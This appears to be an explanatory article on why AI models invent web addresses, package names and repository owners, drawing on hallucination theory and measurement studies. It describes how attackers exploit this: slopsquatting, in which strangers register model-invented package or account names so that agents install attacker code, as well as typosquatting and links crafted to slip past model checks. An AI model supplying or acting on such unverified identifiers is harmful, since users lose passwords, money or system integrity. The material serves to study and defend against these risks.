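# Web addresses, package names, phone numbers and wallet addresses that AI models cannot verify

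## What an identifier shows and what it hides

AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give people web addresses, software package names, phone numbers and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. An AI agent, a model that can run commands, open pages or make payments, may also install the package or send the money itself. Some of these identifiers are wrong. A wrong one may lead nowhere, or to a stranger waiting for a password or a payment, and the sentence around it can read equally well in either case.

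An identifier is a string that points to one particular thing. In *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)*, the internet standard for web address syntax, Berners-Lee, Fielding and Masinter (2005) describe it as the information that distinguishes one thing from everything else within some scope. They also warn against assuming that an identifier "defines or embodies the identity of what is referenced". For example, a visitor can use a house number to find a house in a street but can't learn from it who lives there.

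An identifier's controller is the person or organisation that decides what it leads to. The World Wide Web Consortium's specification *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* uses the term similarly: the controller determines what an identifier refers to. The link between an identifier and its controller is called the binding. A registry, such as PyPI for Python packages or npm for JavaScript packages, records which identifiers exist and who holds them.

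The binding between an identifier and what it identifies is stored outside the model and can change. Berners-Lee and colleagues call web addresses "late-binding", meaning that what a visitor gets depends on when they visit. The standard does not require an address to keep identifying the same thing. A company can let a domain lapse the week after a model's training ends, and somebody else can register it.

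An identifier is opaque if its text does not establish who controls it. Wallet addresses and phone numbers are obviously opaque, since they mean nothing to a reader. Domains and package names are also opaque, even though they contain words. Familiar words make an address easier to remember, but whoever controls the address can attach anything to it. W3C therefore advises software not to infer what a thing is from its address. In its example, an address on a weather site that ends in "vancouver" might lead to somebody's photo album. Domains and package names may well mislead readers more than wallet addresses do, because their words can make them look official.

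A reader who knows that a company holds example.com can conclude that help.example.com exists with that company's permission. The part of help.example.com that someone has to register is example.com, which *ClaimMirage* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) calls the registrable domain. Its holder can normally create anything to the left of it, or delegate that power. The address doesn't show who holds example.com, so the reader has to learn that from another source.

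### Who hands out identifiers

How much an identifier can hide depends partly on how people get one. To get a domain name, a registrant applies to a registrar, which sells names and enters them with the operator of the registry for that ending, such as .com. There are more than two thousand accredited registrars, according to *The Domain Name Registration Process* (2023) from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names. Registrants must supply a name, postal address, email address and phone number. Names are still given out first come, first served, but with many exceptions now, the Estonian Internet Foundation reports from a panel discussion. In many cases registrants must also prove their identity or meet a residence-type requirement, according to *domain registration*, a guide from CENTR, an association of national registries. These checks establish who the applicant is, but not whether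 the name will make people think of somebody else. ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (1999) leaves it to the registrant to judge whether a name infringes anyone's rights.

Package registries work similarly, with fewer formalities. npm asks publishers to avoid names that resemble existing ones or would confuse people about authorship. It enforces part of this automatically through its *new package moniker rules*, announced in December 2017, which block names that differ from an existing one only in punctuation. npm also has scopes, which are prefixes that group one publisher's packages. *npm Scope Squatting*, a June 2026 note from the security vendor SafeDep, describes scopes as first come, first served, with no trademark check. Lev (2024) drafted a policy in *PEP 755* that would let projects reserve a prefix on PyPI, the Python registry.

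| Identifier | Who assigns it | Can a stranger register a free one? | Can the string reveal an error? | Can anyone undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | A registry operator, through a registrar | Usually yes; some endings restrict who may apply | Only a malformed name or an ending that does not exist | A panel or court can take the name away; a password already typed in is gone |
| Software package | The registry, to whoever publishes first | Yes, within the rules on similar names | Only a breach of the naming rules | The registry can remove the package; code that has already run has run |
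| Code repository | The hosting site gives out account names; the account holder names the repository | Yes, under any account name that is free | No | The site can take the repository down; copies remain |
| Phone number | Regulators give blocks of numbers to phone companies, which assign them to customers | Yes, though mostly from the stock a company offers | Only a wrong length or an unused prefix | The caller can hang up; details or money already given are hard to recover |
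| Wallet address | Nobody; software derives it from a secret key | Not a chosen one, since only the matching key makes it usable; anyone can generate new ones | Often a typing slip, where the format has a checksum (characters computed from the rest) | Usually only if the recipient sends the money back |

The wallet row differs from the others because practically nobody will ever hold the key to a wallet address that a model invents, so money sent there is lost without anyone having stolen it. By contrast, a stranger can register an invented domain afterwards and wait for visitors.

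Taking a name away from its holder can also be unsafe. npm's *Dispute Resolution* mentions cases in which a party may have a claim to a name but handing it over would put the software supply at risk, presumably because existing programs would go on fetching whatever the new holder publishes. Once a publisher has released a package under a certain name and version number, npm never lets another package use that pair, but the next version under the same name can contain anything.

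People exploited all this long before language models existed. Typosquatting is the practice of registering a misspelling of a well-known name and waiting for people who mistype or misread it. Combosquatting attaches a plausible word to the correct spelling. Chiba and colleagues illustrate both with a fictional ExampleCorp and the ending .test, which is reserved for such uses: exampel.test is a typo, and example-login.test adds a word. (Slopsquatting, in which someone registers a package name that models invent, is a recent relative.)

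A trademark owner can challenge a domain name only after someone has registered it. The owner must prove that the name is confusingly similar to the mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and uses it in bad faith. An owner who wins can only have the name cancelled or transferred. These rules date from 1999 and are still in force, and all accredited registrars have adopted them, according to ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2026). WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, handled more than 6,200 domain cases in 2025, its highest number so far. Not all of these cases concerned fraud, but in one the holder's use of the domain nearly diverted 800,000 dollars to a fraudulent bank account.

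### Two answers with the same meaning

Suppose that ExampleCorp has registered example.com and a stranger has registered example.org. (In reality, nobody can register either name, because IANA, which manages the internet's reserved names, keeps both for documentation.) A customer asks a chatbot how to change a password. The chatbot could answer "Go to example.com/reset and enter your current password" or "Go to example.org/reset and enter your current password."

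The two answers differ in three characters. Both are polite and on topic, and a summary of either would say to visit the company's reset page. But the first sends the customer to ExampleCorp, and the second gives the customer's password to the stranger. If ExampleCorp forgot to renew its domain and the stranger registered that one as well, the first answer would become as dangerous as the second without any change to its text.

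Developers teach a model safe behaviour largely by example. They collect requests, have the model write several answers to each, and ask people or another model to mark which answers are better and which break a rule. Training then makes answers like the approved ones more likely. A guardrail is a separate filter that blocks model inputs or outputs that it classes as harmful. Developers typically train it on passages with labels such as "violence" or "fraud", and it learns which wording goes with which label.

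In both procedures, the label normally comes from a person or model reading text. A rater who compares the two password answers has no reason to mark one down unless she looks up who holds each domain, and even then her label may go out of date. Developers could instead reward a model for consulting a registry before it answers, or include known malicious domains in a filter's examples. But a filter that has learned only what harmful writing looks like has no basis for flagging "enter your current password". That would fit a result in *Scam2Prompt* (2025), where OpenAI's moderation filter flagged none of 3,452 malicious outputs.

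### The argument and its weak points

The argument can be set out as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Whether an identifier harms the person who follows it depends on who controls it.
2. The text of the identifier does not establish who controls it.
3. Developers trained models' safety behaviour, and the guardrails around them, on text.

If all three hold, a safety-trained model can let through a dangerous identifier as easily as a good one, because they differ in something its training never covered.

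The harm an identifier can do depends mostly on who controls it, but some cases are less clear. Honest companies get hacked. A dead phone number harms someone who urgently needs the line, even though nobody controls it. On a site where anyone can post pages, what matters is who made the page, not who registered the domain.

The text of an identifier does not establish who controls it, but for well-known names a model can often supply that link from its training data. Chiba and colleagues asked five models for the official domains of 64 brands, mostly in technology and software, and between 54 and 61 of the answers matched, depending on the model. A model can therefore often recognise example.org as the wrong domain for a well-known company whose site is at example.com. This makes the limits of the text matter less for famous brands than for a local bank or a package published last month.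 Even for famous brands, the link a model has learned is only as current as its training data.

The premise about training is still a hypothesis, because the studies cited here measure only what goes into models and what comes out, and none has traced the failure inside one. Some evidence supports it. *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (2025) describes a tool in which a small model inside the browser judges web pages, and cautions that the model might flag a harmless page because it "sounds bad". In the tests, a smaller model let through a malware page that had no visibly bad content, only a script that attacked the browser. A model that judges by wording would be expected to make this mistake, but a larger model caught the same page because it recognised the obfuscated script. The page's text therefore did contain a clue, and the smaller model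 missed its significance. A bare domain name may contain no clue at all.

Chiba and colleagues came closer to a direct test because they gave the models only names, sometimes with the brand's official domain for comparison. Adding a phrase such as "not-phishing" to a brand-like name changed how often several models raised an alert, although the phrase is no evidence of who holds the name. Alerts became less frequent in some settings and more frequent in others, and the phrase hardly changed one model's alert rate when the official domain was provided. These results show that wording can sway the models' judgments, but not that safety training is the reason.

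A rival explanation is that models often have the relevant knowledge but don't use it unless asked. If so, a plain instruction to check should recover much of the loss, at least for domains that were already notorious when training ended. If the model lacks the information, telling it to be careful should help little, while giving it a lookup tool should help a lot.

### Supplying, accepting and checking

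A model supplies an identifier when it puts one into an answer or a piece of code. It accepts one when it judges or acts on a string from a user, a web page or a log file. A model can supply a bad identifier without an attacker being involved, and it can always choose not to give one. When a model accepts an identifier, an attacker may have written the string to get past it. *MalURLBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 61,845 attacks of this kind, built around malicious links. An agent can supply an identifier and accept the result within a minute, by choosing a package name from memory and then installing whatever the registry returns.

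Software can run an existence check, which shows whether an identifier exists, or an ownership check, which shows who controls it. Existence checks are easy to run, and developers already use them. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a system that writes research reports from web sources and marks a link as suspect if its hostname does not resolve, meaning that the internet's directory has no entry for it. The system also checks the link's form, for instance for an "@" sign, which can place a trusted-looking name in front of the real destination. A stranger's domain with an ordinary spelling passes all these checks from the day it goes live. An existence check can even mislead, since it rejects an invented name that nobody holds yet but accepts the same name once a squatter has bought it.

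An ownership check is harder because it needs a trustworthy source that links the identifier to its owner. Registrars hold registrants' contact details but commonly withhold them from the public, and a person's name in a record would not show that he acts for ExampleCorp. Often the best evidence is indirect, such as a link from a page the company is already known to run or a number printed on the back of a bank card. Comparing a suspect name with a list of brands does not establish ownership. Chiba and colleagues state that such a match supplies context and is "not an ownership check". It can suggest which company a name resembles, but a stranger posing as that company would choose the name for that resemblance.

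## Why models invent identifiers

A model that doesn't check an identifier has to produce it from what it learned in training. It writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far, and usually picks one of the more likely ones. This procedure doesn't require the finished identifier to be real.

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to copy a project from the code-hosting site GitHub to their machine, but gives only the project's name. A GitHub address also contains the owner's account name, so the model has to fill that in. If the training text mentions the project often, the same account name nearly always comes before the project's name, and the model writes that one. If the training text never mentions the project, the model relies on patterns in the many other addresses it was trained on. Many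 projects sit under an account with the project's own name, and others sit under a company that the name brings to mind. The model gives a high probability to an owner that fits one of these patterns. It writes that owner followed by the project's name from the request, which produces a well-formed address that looks like the real ones.

Models guess web addresses in the same way, but a wrong guess can be harmless. A model that has never seen ExampleCorp's help page might offer help.example.com, because many companies use similar addresses for theirs. If the page doesn't exist, the customer gets an error message, since only ExampleCorp can create anything under example.com. A wrong GitHub address can be more dangerous, because the model is guessing the account name, and whoever holds that account controls what the visitor downloads.

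Models also invent details about non-existent things that users name. In one example from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user in a hurry asked for help with an npm package that does not exist, and 16 of 17 models answered as though it did. The largest of the 16 supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip. The model with the lowest rate of invention in the study said another non-existent package came from Microsoft, which gives a reader less reason to look it up.

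Owners may be especially hard for models to get right because people write more about tools than about the people who make them. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models about 4,685 people, tools and other subjects, and counted a subject as recognised only if the model stated a specific, correct fact that wasn't in the question. On average, 87% of the models recognised an open-source project and 40% recognised a working researcher. In one pair, 78% recognised the tool and 22% its author. Naming the tool in the question about its author made practically no difference. The study tested facts about people, not account names, but a model that has learned about a project and not its maker is missing the owner's part of the address.

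### Facts that appear once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) establishes a minimum rate at which calibrated models hallucinate arbitrary facts. Unlike arithmetic, these facts can't be derived from a rule. An example is what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Who owns a given account or phone number is mostly arbitrary too.

The proof builds on an estimate by Alan Turing that I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose ten training sentences each state who owns a project. Four are about project A, three about project B, and one each about C, D and E. Because three of the ten sentences are about a project that appears only once, Turing's estimate is that about 30% of further sentences from the same source will be about projects that haven't appeared yet. If many projects have appeared only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared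 yet.

A model that predicts this kind of text well has to give about 30% of its probability to statements it has never seen, because about 30% of new sentences concern unseen projects. It has no way to tell which of these statements are true. Each project has one correct owner and thousands of conceivable wrong ones, so nearly all of that 30% goes to false statements.

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound puts this into a formula:

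$$g(H) \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis}(g,p) - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

- $g$ is the model's probability distribution over statements and $H$ is the set of plausible falsehoods, so $g(H)$ is the rate at which the model produces falsehoods.
- $n$ is the number of training documents, and $\widehat{MF}$, the "monofact" rate, is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by $n$.
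- $p$ is the distribution of facts in the kind of text that the training documents come from. $\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)$ measures miscalibration: it groups statements by the probability that the model gives them and compares that probability with how often such statements really occur.
- $s$ describes how rare truths are. There are at most $e^{-s}$ times as many facts as falsehoods.
- $\delta$ is the chance that the inequality fails.

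The last two terms are tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training set is large. That leaves the share of facts that appear only once in the training set, minus miscalibration.

The bound needs strong conditions. It assumes that the world does not change and that the documents are independent draws, each with at most one fact and no errors. It also assumes that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected share of future text. Kalai and Vempala also prove versions with looser conditions, but these give weaker guarantees. In one of them, the error term grows with the size of the training set, and *Innovation* (2026), which adds further bounds, points out that this version guarantees nothing useful when the set is large enough.

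In this first model, a program generates text without anyone asking it a question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds questions and the answer "I don't know". The paper begins by comparing a language model's error rate when it writes answers with its error rate when it sorts them into valid answers and errors. The mixture to be sorted is half valid answers and half random errors, and an answer is sorted as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The paper proves that the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in sorting, less some correction terms. For facts without any pattern, sorting is no better than tossing a coin, so the model sorts half the answers wrongly and its error rate in writing approaches 100%.

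For arbitrary facts they derive the following bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here err is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with a real answer, divided by $N$. The smallest number of plausible wrong answers that any question has is $m$. The symbol $\delta$ now stands for miscalibration, measured over all the answers to which the model gives a probability above $1/m$. It is the difference between how often those answers occur in the model's output and in the training distribution. The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently for each question.

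Suppose that the training data contains 100 million questions of the form "who owns this repository?", all with real answers, and that 20 million of them appear only once. Each question has 10,000 plausible wrong answers, and miscalibration is 0.02. The four terms are then 0.2, 0.02, 0.0002 and 0.0146. Subtracting the last three from the first shows that the model must answer wrongly at least 16.5% of the time. The theorem also gives an upper bound, under which some efficient method yields a perfectly calibrated model that is wrong at most about 20.1% of the time. Both bounds are close to the singleton rate of 20%. With only 10,000 training examples, the last term would be 0.90, which would make the lower bound negative and therefore uninformative.

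Kalai and colleagues argue that miscalibration should be small. If a model put too much or too little probability on its more confident answers overall, simply rescaling those probabilities would improve its score at predicting text. Training adjusts the model to improve that score, so it tends to remove the mismatch.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation by experiment. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films, and varied how often the facts repeated. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false output rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which lowers the bound and is consistent with false output rising more slowly than the share of facts seen once. They also trained four language models further on made-up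 biographies, and these models invented less when fewer facts appeared only once. In the smallest model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut false statements by roughly 40% but worsened calibration. These were versions of T5 and GPT-2, which are far smaller than current models, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

### What the bounds leave out

Identifiers are not completely arbitrary, because people follow conventions when they choose them. Kalai and Vempala note that a model may invent less where facts follow patterns it can learn, and a naming habit is such a pattern. It makes some guesses right. It also makes wrong guesses resemble each other, across attempts and across models, and the bounds contain nothing about that. (Models repeat invented package names too.)

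Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong when they appear many times in training. That agrees with the brand test by Chiba and colleagues, in which models gave most of the official domains correctly. However, the theory assumes that facts don't change, and domains can lapse.

The bounds apply to questions in the same mixture as the training text. A project that began after training ended doesn't appear in that text, and the singleton rate, which is based on facts seen once in training, can't be used to predict how many people will ask about it. If users mostly ask about this month's projects, the model could be wrong far more often than the singleton rate suggests. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of mismatch between training and use as a separate cause of error.

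It can also be hard to tell when a model's training data ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several models with more than one partial cutoff, possibly because developers used data of different ages at different stages of training. Some models state a cutoff that is too early, yet invent events dated well after the real one. A model's stated cutoff is therefore a poor guide to which identifiers its training data might include.

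Finally, a model can decline to answer. One that always replied "I don't know" would never invent anything, but it would be useless and would predict text badly. The bounds apply to models at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Later stages can teach it to abstain, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that invention is not inevitable.

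Kalai and colleagues attribute models' continued guessing to the way developers score their answers. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, traces unwarranted guessing to both next-word prediction and scoring by accuracy. This explanation seems plausible for identifiers, but the tests are general, and the argument does not show how much these tests contribute to guessing about web addresses or package names.

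To abstain, a model also needs some signal that it lacks the knowledge. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features inside Gemma 2, a small Google model, that respond differently to names the model knows and names it doesn't, such as that of a made-up plant. Training can use this signal. Asking the model directly works less well. When Li and Shi asked models which of two names they recognised better, the answers followed how well known the names were across all the models, and were almost unrelated to what the particular model had got right. Even when a model abstains, the rest of its reply can be wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026) inspected 64 replies in which models had abstained on something non-existent, and found that 17.2% contained an invention or error about something related.

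### Repositories requested by name

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, measured what models do when a user names a repository without its owner. They asked six models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) to print a command for cloning each of 15 repositories from memory. Ten of the repositories dated from 2025 and had been on GitHub's list of trending projects, and the other five dated from 2013 to 2018. The researchers sent each request to each model 100 times, for 9,000 requests in all, and compared the owners in the answers with GitHub's records.

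The models got the owner wrong in 92.4% of cases for the recent repositories and in 0.9% for the old ones. For seven of the ten recent repositories, no model ever named the right owner. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the recent set but was wrong 72.3% of the time, and both Gemini models were wrong every time. On the old set, 25 of the 30 combinations of model and repository had no errors.

Spira and colleagues think that the training data explains the gap. They report that models correctly identified the owner of a recent repository only when the repository was older than the model's official cutoff. Training data probably does explain most of the gap, but the old repositories were also much more famous. Each had over 180,000 stars, which are GitHub's version of bookmarks, while most of the recent ones had between 8,000 and 30,000. Separating age from fame would require old repositories that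 few people have heard of. Fifteen repositories is also a small sample, even with hundreds of questions about each.

The study also does not test the bounds directly. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), one can estimate a model's rate of invention from simple counts in its training data if the model is well calibrated. Spira and colleagues had no such counts for these commercial models. The models had also been through later training, and at least some were badly calibrated on these questions. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, gave the same wrong owner for one project in all 100 answers. The study does support the simpler idea behind the theory, that a model without the relevant fact will usually produce a plausible substitute.

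Models often substituted the project's own name for the owner's, in 46–47% of the addresses from the GPT models, 15–38% of those from Gemini and 10–16% of those from Claude. In 34–64% of addresses, they named a real account unrelated to the project. For four of the ten recent projects, Claude Opus 4.5 most often named Anthropic, its maker, as the owner. Five of the models sometimes wrote a placeholder such as "username", which at least shows the reader that something is missing.

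Some models repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, and others gave as many as 91 different wrong answers in 100 attempts. Of the answers about recent repositories, 27% named an owner account that did not exist, so a stranger could have registered it.

### When the assistant searches first

A coding assistant can search the web for a repository's address before cloning it. Spira and colleagues tested this with Cursor CLI, a terminal assistant that lets the user choose the model. They combined three models, five recent repositories and up to nine wordings of the request, and 1,381 of the 1,500 runs produced an address that could be scored as correct or wrong. The address was correct in 877 of the 939 runs where the assistant searched first, compared with 4 of the 442 where it didn't.

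How often it searched depended heavily on the model and the wording. The table gives averages over the five repositories, and each pair of figures comes from 100 runs.

| Wording of the request | Gemini 3 Flash: searched | Gemini 3 Flash: wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.5: searched | Claude Sonnet 4.5: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clone X" | 99% | 12% | 21% | 79% |
| "I need to clone X" | 95% | 13% | 53% | 49% |
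| "print a shell command to clone X" | 2% | 98% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 behaved much like Gemini. A user could hardly guess that Gemini nearly always gives a wrong address when asked to print the command rather than to clone the project.

The comparison between runs with and without a search is observational, because the models determined when to search. The two groups therefore differ in model, wording and repository, and some of the gap could come from those differences. Switching the search tool on and off at random would be a cleaner test. However, the researchers chose the wording, which presumably doesn't change what a model has memorized. When a change of wording made Gemini stop searching, its error rate rose from 12% to 98%, which is fairly good evidence that searching itself reduces errors.

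Search rates differed between assistants too. In a separate test on all ten recent repositories, Gemini CLI, Google's terminal assistant, searched in about 15% of runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 82% of the addresses it produced were wrong. In Cursor CLI, four of six models searched in 59–99% of runs and were wrong in 1.5–8%. Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors in 155 usable runs in Cursor CLI, although most of its answers from memory had been wrong.

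Searching did not always help. One repository shared its name with something else, and all three models chose the wrong one about half the time, even when the user phrased the request as a question. A model can also alter a name before looking it up. In a related test, Spira and colleagues asked assistants to install a popular add-on from an online marketplace. In 80–100% of runs, depending on the model, the assistant dropped a word from the add-on's name, leaving a name that nobody had registered. The researchers suspect this happens because the marketplace's instructions repeat that word so often that the models may treat it as filler.

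Spira and colleagues also showed, on their own test machines, that an agent that fetches the wrong repository can run an attacker's code. They reported this to the companies involved. GitHub said that letting people create repositories under unused names is expected behaviour, and that the risk comes from models and the assistants built on them. Anthropic said that its bug bounty programme excludes hallucinations, and that the assistants were other companies' products. Google filed a bug for its product team to evaluate.

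## Invented package names and who registers them

Programmers install other people's code with a package manager, such as pip for Python or npm for JavaScript. When a programmer types "pip install" and a name, pip requests that name from PyPI, the Python Package Index. If PyPI has a package under that name, pip normally downloads the latest version compatible with the machine, along with any other packages it needs. Otherwise, PyPI returns an error and pip installs nothing.

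At first, an invented name does no harm beyond wasting a minute. But anyone with an email address can register it, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a first upload, as Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. Once someone does, the install command that used to fail installs whatever that person has published. The code may run before the developer has looked at it, because npm packages can contain scripts that npm runs automatically during installation, as the security company Koi Security explained in October 2025.

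Some invented names stay harmless. Claude Haiku 4.5 once wrote code that loads @opentelemetry/auto, which doesn't exist. The @opentelemetry scope already holds 170 packages, so a stranger can't publish there.

The security researcher Bar Lanyado showed in 2023 that people install packages that AI models invent. After noticing that models recommended a package that did not exist, he uploaded a harmless one under that name. It got more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to the security company Aikido. The Chinese company Alibaba had copied the install command into the instructions for one of its public projects. The name was also the command that starts a real tool, so some people may have guessed it without help from a model.

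The practice got its name, "slopsquatting", in April 2025. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the word and Andrew Nesbitt with popularising it. It combines "slop", a term for careless AI output, with "typosquatting".

### The 2024 baseline

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, was the first large study of how often models invent packages. The researchers tested three commercial models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) and 13 open models that people can run themselves, such as CodeLlama and DeepSeek Coder. About half the requests were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. For the rest, the researchers had a language model turn descriptions of popular packages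 into coding tasks. All 16 models wrote Python and 14 also wrote JavaScript, producing 576,000 code samples in total.

It is hard to tell from a piece of code which packages it needs, because a module's name can differ from the name of the package that contains it. Python programs load the image library Pillow, for example, with the line "import PIL". Spracklen and colleagues therefore searched for install commands, which appeared in 7% of the output, instead of relying on import lines. They also gave each code sample back to the model that wrote it and asked which packages the code needed, then asked the same about the original request. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from a list of all PyPI or npm packages dated 10 January 2024.

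The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 440,445 of those mentions (19.7%) referred to packages that did not exist, with 205,474 distinct invented names. The commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named and the open models 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Spracklen and colleagues measured rates of 5.76% for GPT-3.5 and 4.05% for GPT-4, while Lanyado's earlier tests had found rates of over 20% for both.

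They call their rates a lower bound, because an invented name that a squatter had already registered would count as real. The rates could also be too high, for instance if a model answered with the name of a module instead of its package.

Of the 16 models behind the overall 19.7% figure, 13 were open models from 2024 or earlier, and the commercial models in the same study had much lower rates. People still cite the figure as a fact about AI in general, as *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) did in August 2026.

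### Five models in April 2026

Churilov repeated the measurement with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered the same 39,969 requests once, for a total of 199,840 answers (five are missing). The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all the figures in earlier versions.

| Model | Invented, share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with at least one invented name | Requests refused or left without usable code |
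|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest per answer, mostly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the requests. The differences between the three models with the highest rates per mention are small enough to be due to chance.

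The earlier versions reported 4.62% to 6.10%. They compared names with lists of packages from 2025, so a package that appeared after the list but before the test counted as invented. They also counted module names like PIL as wrong package names, although the code was correct. For the new version, Churilov looked up every candidate name on PyPI or npm by two methods, in two rounds on consecutive days, and treated a name as missing only if all four lookups failed to find it. If a package existed, its creation date showed whether it was older than the model's answer.

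These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, went from 1,394 invented mentions to 1,098. Of the 296 that Churilov removed, 189 were module names of real packages, 51 were packages that had existed all along, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. The other 12 were uncertain cases and one spelling variant. Churilov also withdrew an explanation of why Haiku did better than the larger Sonnet, because it relied on a reasoning setting that neither model had used.

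The 2026 rates lie between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 5.2% average for commercial models in 2024. This rules out a dramatic improvement over those two years, but probably not a moderate one, because the two studies collected names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import lines, while Spracklen and colleagues got many of theirs by asking the models for lists. A model asked to list packages may well name different ones from those it would use in code.

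In 2024 the models invented more package names in JavaScript (21.3% on average, against 15.8% in Python), but in 2026 all five models invented more in Python. Churilov suggests that Python's varied naming habits give a model more ways to go wrong. Part of the difference may also come from how inventions were counted. A Python module can have a different name from the package that contains it, and Churilov's list for recognising module names covers only about 1,157 common ones, so rarer ones still count as inventions. This inflates the Python rate but not the JavaScript rate, because JavaScript code normally loads a package under its published name. The error may explain some of the 2026 gap of two to three and a half points, but probably not all of it.

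Both studies found that models invented package names more often for topics that had recently become popular. In the newer study, 3.10% of package mentions were invented for the more recent Stack Overflow questions, compared with 2.28% for the all-time favourites. "Recent" here means 2023, and the training data of 2026 models presumably includes plenty of text about that year's topics. The lasting gap suggests that the invention rate depends on how much people have written about a package, as well as whether it appeared before the model's training ended. Requests built from package descriptions had an even higher rate, around 5%.

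The requests have been public since January 2025, so the newer models' training data may include them, which would make the rates too low. GPT-5.4-mini was run with minimal reasoning to save money. DeepSeek may have switched to a newer model under the same model name during or soon after the test.

The largest gap is that Churilov tested models answering from memory, not agents that can look packages up. Many developers now use such agents. TrendAI, for example, describes Claude Code running a web search to confirm that a package exists before suggesting it. Searching made a large difference when Spira and colleagues asked assistants for repository addresses. Agents would probably suggest fewer invented package names too, provided that they do search and that nobody has registered the names yet.

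### Names that come back

An invented name is worth registering only if a model will produce it again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 Python requests that had led to invented names and sent each ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% came back all ten times and 39% never came back. Most of the other 18% came back more than once.

Lowering the randomness of the models' output led to somewhat fewer invented names, but restricting the models to their most likely tokens led to slightly more. This fits the finding that some invented names recur, since a name that appears ten times out of ten must be among the model's most likely answers. When asked directly, three of the four models in this part of the study also correctly distinguished invented names from real ones more than 75% of the time, so they had some information that they didn't use when writing the code.

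The 43% comes from repeating identical requests, but real users word their requests differently. In Churilov's data, each model received each request only once, so a name that appears many times must have come from different requests or different models, apart from repeats within one answer.

All five models invented 104 names in common, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. An earlier version of the study reported 127. These 104 names make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. On average, each of the 104 appeared 26 times, while each of the other names appeared fewer than twice. A small group of invented names therefore recurs across requests and companies.

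Spracklen and colleagues had stressed how little models overlap, because 81% of the invented names in their study each came from only one model. A few shared names can still account for much of the output if most distinct names are one-offs. In 2026, two models typically shared about 22% of the names that either of them invented. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 34%, and Churilov could not tell whether that came from similar training data or similar naming habits.

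The shared names tend to look like real ones, and 54 of the 104 are one character away from the name of an existing package. In the 2024 study, only 13.4% of invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, and nearly half were at least six characters away. Another 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages that a model had suggested for Python. Models rarely suggested packages that no longer existed.

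Churilov offers two reasons why models from different companies would produce the same wrong name. The first is that the companies train on much the same public text, in which tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its module name or a nickname. The second is that models extend naming conventions too far. For example, the web framework Ember has modules with names like @ember/service, which look like npm packages but come inside Ember's main package.

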